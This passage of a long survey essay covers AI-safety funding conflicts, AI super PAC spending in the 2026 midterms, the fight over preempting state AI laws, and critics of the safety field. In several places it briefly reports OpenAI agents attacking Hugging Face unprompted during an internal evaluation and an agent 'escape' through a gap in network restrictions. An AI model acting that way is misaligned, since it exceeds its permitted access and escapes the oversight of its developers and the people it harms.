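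PauseAI makes almost the opposite complaint. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Bass thinks the money pays for too much alarm, while Elmore thinks it doesn't go to the people who would do most to stop Anthropic. Both could be right if the funders prefer groups that want AI companies regulated to groups that want them stopped.

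Stan (2026) makes a more careful version of the charge in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, one that doesn't require anyone to instruct researchers to be gentle. If donations to AI watchdogs come from AI wealth, the watchdogs' budgets rise and fall with the value of the companies they scrutinise. Donors also give to people whose judgement they trust, and someone who helped to found Anthropic is unlikely to trust the judgement of a group that thinks the company should not exist.

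Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". To support this, Coefficient's defenders can point out that the funders and grantees disclose their ties, that grantees criticise Anthropic, and that the couple gave up their personal interest in the stake.

Most of the ties above are public because the people involved disclosed them. Readers can therefore give less weight to what a group says, but the group still depends just as much on its funders.

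The groups' own criticism is better evidence, because an obedient network would not criticise Anthropic like this. Transformer warned in its own article that a flood of Anthropic money could spread a single worldview among the company's watchdogs. METR, the main target of Bass's post, has publicly criticised Anthropic's redactions and risk reports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helps to pay for MIRI, which wants governments to stop Anthropic's research, even though the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led the 2021 investment round in the company. Moskovitz has said on social media that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control.

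The transfer of the stake means that Moskovitz and Tuna will not get richer if Anthropic's shares rise, which answers a charge of personal greed. But a rise still increases what they can give away, so any charity hoping for a grant has the same interest in the share price as before. Selling the shares and buying an index fund would remove most of that interest.

The public record shows that the money and the people overlap, but it contains no known case of Coefficient telling a grantee to soften a finding about Anthropic or punishing one that refused. This doesn't rule out influence, because self-censorship leaves no documents and outsiders rarely see rejected proposals. Coefficient could help by publishing how often it turns down groups that campaign against Anthropic, compared with similar groups that don't. Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is false as a description of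 who pays METR, but without those figures the worry about dependence is reasonable.

### The money about to arrive

The problem is likely to grow. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees will also become millionaires, though they cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The pledges are not legally binding, and a fall in the share price would reduce their value.

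Anthropic is setting up its own fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the listing price, 5% is worth $75 billion, more than ten times what Coefficient has ever given away. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Anthropic suggests it might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI.

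OpenAI's foundation will also be very large. Olson (2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*) expects the two companies' listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings could add $370 billion to philanthropic assets. If donors spend a tenth of that each year, annual American giving would rise by about $37 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

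Much of this will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. But even 1% of $37 billion would give AI safety $370 million a year, more than Coefficient committed to the field in 2025.

Organisations have very different rules about taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR takes none from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from companies' staff when Transformer checked in early 2026. Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, yet Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to review it.

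Coefficient now pools money from many donors, which complicates these rules. An Anthropic engineer could give to one of its AI funds, and the fund could then support an evaluator that would have refused the money if the engineer had donated it directly. A rule on donations therefore needs to cover money that arrives through an intermediary, or the evaluator can remain formally independent while depending on people whose donations it would refuse.

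### Spending on the 2026 midterms

US charities cannot campaign for candidates, so donors fund campaigns through other bodies. The most important are super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. Super PACs that focus on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms. Of this, $27.9 million came from groups opposed to new regulation and $44.4 million from groups in favour.

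*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) takes these totals from Transformer's campaign finance tracker as of 6 November. Transformer has a funder with a view on AI safety, but the tracker uses federal records that anyone can check. The table shows the main groups.

| Group | Who gave or organised | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose, won mostly in safe seats |
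| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm), Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, unions of teachers and professors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Similar to Guardrails Alliance | All six candidates it opposed lost |

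Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and seemed likely to dominate. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how it was struggling a year later. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested, and another donor, Ron Conway, regretted giving. It even spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

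Anthropic barred the money it gave Public First's nonprofit arm from being spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). This keeps the gift out of the super PACs, but a network that gets $40 million for its other work can more easily spend its remaining donations on campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million. Anthropic has also ruled out using the shares in its new fund for lobbying or political gifts, but it can still make such gifts from its other money.

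### Why the totals differ

Some accounts put AI political money as high as $180 million. Those totals are what donors gave, while $72.3 million is what super PACs spent to support or oppose candidates. Leading the Future's opening $100 million and Anthropic's $40 million come to $140 million, but Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, and Anthropic's gift was not for elections. Donations also pay for staff, offices, polling and advertising about issues rather than candidates.

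Even the counts of spending differ. Hashim and Irwin reported in mid-October that Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million, slightly more than the tracker's total for that whole side three weeks later. The two figures cannot have covered exactly the same transactions. The totals will also change, since the groups had until 3 December to file their accounts of the final weeks.

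By Sledge's count, Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races, so anyone who judges their influence by the November results is looking at a small part of what they paid for.

### What the results say about influence

Groups in favour of regulation spent more and did better, but 2026 was a wave election in which Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. Gage names nine candidates whom Public First backed. All four Democrats won, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only one of the five Republicans who did. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for eight of the nine.

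The candidates opposed by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost in 11 cases out of 11, but that record is less impressive than it sounds. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 cases cover only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. If each of those nine had an 85% chance of losing anyway, all nine would lose about 23% of the time without the advertisements, and more often in a wave, which moves many races in the same direction. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat in Los Angeles, so a swing to the Democrats cannot explain his defeat, but that is only one race.

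Public opinion is another possible explanation. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The industry also lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The super PACs may have benefited from this mood more than they created it. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing candidates these groups supported or opposed with similar candidates in similar districts where the groups spent nothing.

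A party wave can't decide a primary, because all the candidates belong to the same party. The most expensive primary was the Democratic one in New York's 12th district, where the two big networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who supports AI regulation. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that against him, so most of the rest was presumably spent supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

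## Critics of the field: investors, AI Now and the "normal technology" view

Almost every organisation described so far assumes that AI could soon become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that somebody should prepare for it. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz think that slowing AI down would do more harm than AI itself. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thinks talk of superintelligence mainly helps the companies trying to build it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the world, but only as fast as institutions can change.

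### The case for acceleration

Andreessen and Horowitz run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and were among the biggest donors to the super PAC Leading the Future. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen argued that if AI is slowed down, people will die whom better AI would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million deaths, more than twice as many as the epidemic causes in Righetti's main scenario. Delay would also cost money. The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year, so one extra percentage point of growth is worth more than $1 trillion in the first year alone.

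People who want a slowdown can accept this arithmetic and also count the lives a delay might save. Six million is 0.075% of the eight billion people alive, so a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent 50 million deaths a year, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.6 points. The AI Futures Project thinks a careful slowdown would cut it by far more than that. Most proposals would also let hospitals and drug companies keep using the models they already have, so the delay would cause fewer deaths.

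The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the risk. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen called it a category error to think that AI might decide to kill people, because software has no wants of its own. That became harder to believe after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The attack shows that software can cause serious harm while pursuing something its developers never asked for, though it doesn't show that an AI would want to kill anyone.

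Andreessen's other complaint is about regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. He compared AI regulation to America's ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was harmful, while bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competitors. He likened worried researchers to the Baptists and AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

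Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies, as several laws and bills on frontier AI do. The accusation of self-interest also applies to investors, since a firm that invests in AI start-ups profits from light regulation. It is better to judge a rule by who must comply with it and who can punish violations than by anyone's motives.

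Investors also object to having 50 sets of state rules. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect decide how the model behaves everywhere, including in states whose voters chose otherwise. This is a good argument for a national law, but a much weaker one for cancelling state laws while no national law exists.

### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

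President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no power to cancel state laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but states have to obey their own laws until Congress or a court overrides them.

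Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, became the test case. The president claimed in his order that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results", as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. Sacks said that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity policies), according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Jenner & Block suggested in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the administration might be turning to the courts because it had failed in Congress.

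No court had ruled by 14 May, when Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislature had already amended the law, so the federal government was not solely responsible.

In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the agency has no power to override state laws either. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that other states were still increasing their regulation of AI six months after the order.

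Congress has begun to offer federal AI rules in exchange for preempting state laws. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also have required the leading companies to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption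 of state laws* (2026)).

In September, Senate negotiators went further on safety, seeking to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while again overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from giving AI developers new duties in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does.

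Suppose federal law gives a company 15 days to report a serious incident and California gives it three. Under ordinary preemption, California's deadline would no longer apply. Under a federal floor, it would still apply, so companies would still face different rules in different states. It would be harder to decide whether a state law is "more protective" if, for example, it demanded a much more detailed report but allowed 30 days to write it.

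Seventeen months after the Senate's vote, Congress has still not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so a federal minimum standard is now more likely than the freeze on state laws that investors wanted.

### AI Now: who gains from talk of superintelligence

The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded in New York in 2017, disagrees with the investors about almost everything, but agrees that fear of superintelligence is good for big companies. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and West (2025) call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything seems to justify any sacrifice.

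They say the promise of AGI helps the industry in several ways. It attracts money for ever larger data centres, which only a few companies can afford. It makes the technology seem inevitable, so governments feel excused from regulating the systems people already use. It also makes today's harms look small. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate, saying AI has the best chance of solving climate change. Finally, it leads people to treat engineers as the experts on everything, when nurses should have a say in how hospitals use AI and parents in whether schools scan their children's faces.

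Brennan and colleagues think that warnings of extinction have much the same effect. The warnings advertise how powerful the product is, strengthen the case for racing China, and reduce the debate to whether AI development should go faster or slower. Meanwhile, they write, AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Employers use it to monitor workers, shops use it to charge each customer a different price, and immigration authorities use it in ways that violate people's rights.

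The institute therefore tries to persuade unions, local campaigns and state governments more than national security officials. It wants to ban the most harmful uses of AI, stop companies from assessing themselves, and break up the largest companies. AI Now Institute's *Research Archives* lists two publications from April 2026: a guide to help states and cities stop the spread of data centres, and the second part of a study of apps that hire nurses by the shift. In October the institute co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed expanding the state's moratorium on data centres.

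Some of this criticism is right. People who feared superintelligence helped to start the race towards it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, and OpenAI and Anthropic both began with promises to build AI safely. But a warning can be true even if somebody profits from it, just as companies that sell fire insurance profit from worry about a real danger.

The report's technical claims have held up badly. It cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, as well as scholars who argue that models can only remix what people have already created. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem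 for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The report also said that AI had no profitable uses, even on the horizon. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That figure is revenue rather than profit, so there could still be a bubble.

Boyan Milanov, a researcher at AI Now, blames the summer's incidents on the companies' failure to follow standard cybersecurity practice, and the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*. Khlaaf recommends established methods of risk assessment. Bad security certainly contributed, since OpenAI's September escape began with a gap in its network restrictions. But the incident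 also worried people who study misalignment, because ordinary software does not search for such gaps.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about extinction made people more worried about it but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Campaigners have also started to combine the two causes. The supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as well as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI.

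Legislators, however, have limited time and trade concessions. The June draft in Congress is probably the best evidence for AI Now's view. It offered federal rules on catastrophic risks in exchange for freezing state laws on AI development, which is why consumer groups objected. Safety organisations that want to refute AI Now could refuse to support such trades.

In August 2026 Amba Kak, who runs AI Now with Sarah Myers West, said the era of looking to technology executives for answers to social and political questions was over (Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026)). METR had to accept redactions at Anthropic, which supports at least part of her claim.

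### AI as a normal technology

AI Now thanks Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, among others, for contributions to *Artificial Power*. He and Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they compared AI to electricity, the car and the internet, which changed almost everything but took time to do so.

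They divide the process into stages. Invention produces a new method or model, innovation turns it into a useful product, and diffusion is its spread through society. Jotwell, a review of legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and the law firms that must be persuaded to adopt the tool. A laboratory can finish the first stage in months, while the last can take decades. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

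AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan wrote more generally that testing a model "doesn't tell us if products are useful" (Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*).

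The essay makes two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that businesses and governments will adopt AI slowly, however capable it becomes. The second is that AI won't soon become a superintelligence that escapes human control, because it has to work in the real world to learn many of the skills that matter. The first could be true even if the second is false. Offices might then look much the same in 2030 even though a single company had an AI that nobody could control.

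Some critics think the name "normal technology" misleads people about how large a change Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the effective altruism forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe human chief executives deferring to AI systems on most of a company's big decisions, which few people would call normal. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI with familiar tools such as audits, regulation and competition, even if its effects are large.

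### What they agreed with the authors of *AI 2027*

In July 2025 Kapoor attended a CSET workshop with the researcher Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised not to find any. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised until they could all accept it.

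The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists 11 points of agreement. All five expected AI to be at least as important as the internet and to beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail to book a flight reliably by the end of 2029. They also thought that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if it arrived within a decade, it would not be a normal technology.

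They also agreed on a good deal of policy. In their view, nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let it control critical systems. Companies should be open about their safety measures, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Governments should have enough technical staff to follow what the companies are doing, and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which all five thought could be catastrophic.

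The table shows where they still differed.

| | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How strong AGI would come about | Rapid progress once AI automates AI research | Gradual learning from use in the real world |
| When | More likely than not within ten years | Not any time soon |
| What high benchmark scores mean | Some are important evidence that AI research will soon be automated | Little about whether AI can do a whole job |
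| When AI will do simple everyday tasks reliably | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| Alignment | Essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Helpful, along with other controls |

### The two claims after 2026

All five authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, a forecast that was wrong within a year. In September 2026 about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

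These proofs are strong evidence against the view that today's methods can't produce original work of the highest quality, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific claim about learning from the real world. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can try millions of ideas and find out at once which ones work, but a new drug or a management decision has to be tested in the real world.

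AI research falls in between. It needs expensive experiments, but these run on computers, and the company running them decides for itself how quickly to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have written about recursive self-improvement (RSI) that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That speedup is a step towards RSI but not yet an intelligence explosion, and the experiment bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied could still prevent one. But the capability claim is much harder to defend than it was in April 2025.

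The claim about adoption has held up better, although AI has spread very quickly and more than a billion people now use it. The $100 billion in revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was more than leading forecasters had expected by the end of the year, but still less than 0.1% of world output. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that many people could use AI without using it much. They cited a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

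The effects on jobs are visible but modest so far. In November 2026, Axios reported on research finding that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a little under 1% of all American jobs. The researchers named AI only as a possible cause. Call centres ought to be among the easiest workplaces to automate, yet Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found that worldwide employment in them was just 5.3% below its 2023 peak. This looks more like the early years of a normal technology than the sudden replacement of office workers, though it is weak evidence of what more capable models will do.

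Slow adoption protects people less than it might seem to. Hospitals and law firms take years to trust a new system, but criminals can use one to write malware without anyone's approval. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an evaluation inside OpenAI, before any customer had adopted them. If the greatest dangers come from AI companies' own use of their models, slow adoption by everyone else does little to reduce them.

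### Resilience or prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly advise building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm whatever form it takes. They prefer defences close to where the harm would happen. For example, an AI asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can look for suspicious links and senders. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because this would concentrate power and one failure could then affect everyone.

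Much of this is worth doing whichever forecast is right. Better cybersecurity would have helped against this summer's agents, and Mazarr at RAND recommends resilience for reasons that have more to do with war. If the fears about superintelligence turn out to be wrong, society would lose little from resilience measures but a great deal from a long halt.

Resilience depends on surviving the first disaster and learning from it. It would do little against an AI that could defeat every defence at once, the outcome that MIRI and *AI 2027* warn about most. Someone who gives that outcome even a 5% chance has good reason to want some prevention as well. The two approaches conflict most directly over openly available models. Narayanan and Kapoor want many people to have powerful AI so that defenders can use it too, while Plan A would ban new advanced models that people could run on their own machines.

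## How a newcomer can read the field and enter it

A newcomer to AI strategy meets dozens of organisations with similar names and overlapping staff. Several people have published maps of the field, but they sort it for different purposes, and the details can go out of date within weeks.

### The published maps

Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts American AI politics into six factions. The Tech Right wants fast progress and light regulation, while MAGA Populists support Trump but distrust the technology companies. The Pragmatists work on the text of bills, and the other three factions are AI Safety, AI Ethics and the AI Populists. Most of the factions differ over what AI is, but the AI Populists care more about who has power over it, so they can campaign against data centres without having a view on superintelligence.

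The September edition includes a short dictionary, which may be the most useful part for a beginner. Gage explains that "safety" can mean preventing extinction, discrimination or harm to children, and that the Tech Right often sees the word as a cover for regulatory capture. "Democratise AI" means open models and less regulation to Andreessen Horowitz, but public ownership to the AI Populists.

In a guide that began as a talk for new AI journalists, Justen sorts people into "tribes" whose members share beliefs about AI, a sense of belonging, and practical things such as events, funders and online forums. This definition excludes Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view, because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it. It also excludes China hawks, because people in Washington use "beat China" to argue for opposite policies. Readers can therefore infer little about a group's influence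 from its absence from the guide.

Directories cover more organisations but explain less about their views. The AISafety map, which people in the AI safety community maintain, sorts organisations by activity. It lists both ControlAI and GovAI under governance, although ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and GovAI does not campaign. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* aims to cover everyone who could shape American policy, including unions, investors and congressional offices. It is meant to help build a new alliance from the people it lists.

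| Map | Who made it | What it sorts by | What it leaves out | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gage's factions | Head of the Higher Ground Institute | Political beliefs, allies and money | Most of the world outside the US | November 2026 |
| Justen's tribes | Employee of an AI journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds | Beliefs and community | Academics, China hawks, the "normal technology" view | Late 2025 |
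| AISafety map | People in the AI safety community | Activity, such as research or funding | Critics such as AI Now | March 2026 |
| *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* | A group that wants a new policy alliance | Type of institution | Other countries | Unfinished test version |

All of these sources go out of date quickly. Gage's September edition put Anthropic's gifts to Public First at $20 million, and the November edition put them at $40 million. The AISafety map still listed GovAI in Oxford 11 months after it moved to London.

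Some overviews of the field also make an argument. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, presents a range of competing voices rather than two sides. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) divides politicians into two coalitions. It calls the one that wants faster adoption "pragmatic" and the one that wants to restrain AI companies "progressive" and "populist", though someone who wanted a slowdown would probably choose different labels.

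Maps built from public statements miss people who keep their views private, as many officials do. *AI discourse analyzed* has this weakness because it used AI to sort about 740 Twitter accounts into five groups based on 400,000 posts. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counts 42 senators (42% of the Senate) and 120 representatives (28% of the House) in the next Congress who have taken catastrophic risk from AI seriously in public. However, a public statement commits a politician to much less than a vote does. The AI model Claude also did the first grading, and Amram checked the senators more thoroughly than the representatives.

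### Placing an unfamiliar organisation

For a single organisation, a newcomer does better to ask what it wants, how soon it expects powerful AI, what it wants done about the pace of AI development, whom it tries to persuade and who funds it. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, is a good test of these questions because it doesn't fit neatly into any camp.

The Foundation for American Innovation began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and took its present name in 2023, according to its *About* page. It wants technology to serve American prosperity and security, and policymakers and technologists to work together much more closely. Almost any technology think tank could agree with those aims, so a newcomer can learn more from the foundation's publications than from its mission.

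On 2 November 2026, FAI renamed its AI policy work "Super Intelligence Policy". President Trump had told federal agencies to use that term for all AI five weeks earlier, so the new name looks like flattery. But Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, uses it only for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways, and recommends that the administration do the same. (He also released a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" on every page, which does the opposite.)

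Superintelligence is already here by Hammond's definition. Most people in AI strategy use a stricter definition, which he thinks AI may also meet soon, though he gives no date. He worries about cyberattacks, broken encryption, and government AI agents with secret loyalties, which Forethought also studies. He is excited about faster science and manufacturing in space.

In his announcement, he calls for national readiness but not for a slowdown. That is not necessarily FAI's position, because FAI generally takes no institutional positions and lets its staff disagree in public.

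FAI mainly tries to persuade people in government. Its office is next to the Capitol, and in March 2026 it launched a separate lobbying body, FAI Action. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at FAI, says in *Biography* that he was the main staff drafter of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. He is also a visiting fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation and advises METR. Hammond previously worked at the Niskanen Center, another think tank, and as an economist for the Canadian government (Hammond 2026). These careers suggest good access to Republican officials and some interest in independent testing of AI.

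FAI's donors disagree with one another. Its foundation supporters have included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the conservative Sarah Scaife Foundation. Its corporate supporters and event sponsors have included Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The list of supporters gives no amounts or dates, but a funder's records can supply some of them. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* records a grant of $552,500, and its *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* records another of $423,500. Funders usually make an exit grant when they plan to stop supporting a group, so Coefficient may no longer fund FAI even though it is on the list.

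The evidence suggests that the group has good access to Republicans and that its AI team expects superintelligence and focuses on preparing for it. On Gage's map, the group would fall somewhere between the Tech Right and the Pragmatists.

Another think tank, the Institute for Progress, also lists Coefficient as a funder and has an FAI executive, Zachary Graves, on its board. But it accepts no donations from companies, so someone worried about corporate influence should treat it differently from FAI.

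### Mistakes that beginners make

A shared funder is weak evidence of a shared view, because funding is better evidence of which groups can afford to exist than of what each will recommend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both FAI and MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that most of a new group of AI think tanks had links to effective altruism. Even so, only some of them were pushing for limits on advanced models.

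Many readers also mistake scenarios for predictions. Axios described *AI 2027* as a report "predicting dire outcomes", although in one of its two endings people regain control of AI. *AI 2040* is not meant as a prediction at all.

Readers need to know when a forecast was made. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation moved by more than a year in about four months, so an older figure quoted in an article may not reflect his current view. It also helps to check which event a forecast is about, since coding automation, AGI and superintelligence could arrive years apart.

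An organisation's account of its own influence is another poor guide. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026) calls 2025 a "remarkable year of growth and impact". Anyone can check financial growth against the tax filings FAI publishes. To judge impact, readers need other evidence, such as an official's statement about where an idea came from. Ball's work on the AI Action Plan doesn't count as FAI's impact, because he did it as a White House official before taking his present post.

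### What to read first

Someone with a free week could read these in order:

1. Justen's guide, because the later items make more sense once a reader knows who dislikes whom and why. Its facts about money and jobs are a year old.
2. *AI 2027*, for a concrete picture of what many people in the field fear.
3. *AI as Normal Technology*, for the best-known case that change will be slower and easier to control.
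4. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, because the two sides state their real disagreements more fairly than their followers do.
5. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, for newer evidence than any of the first four, and for a sense of how much the companies keep secret.
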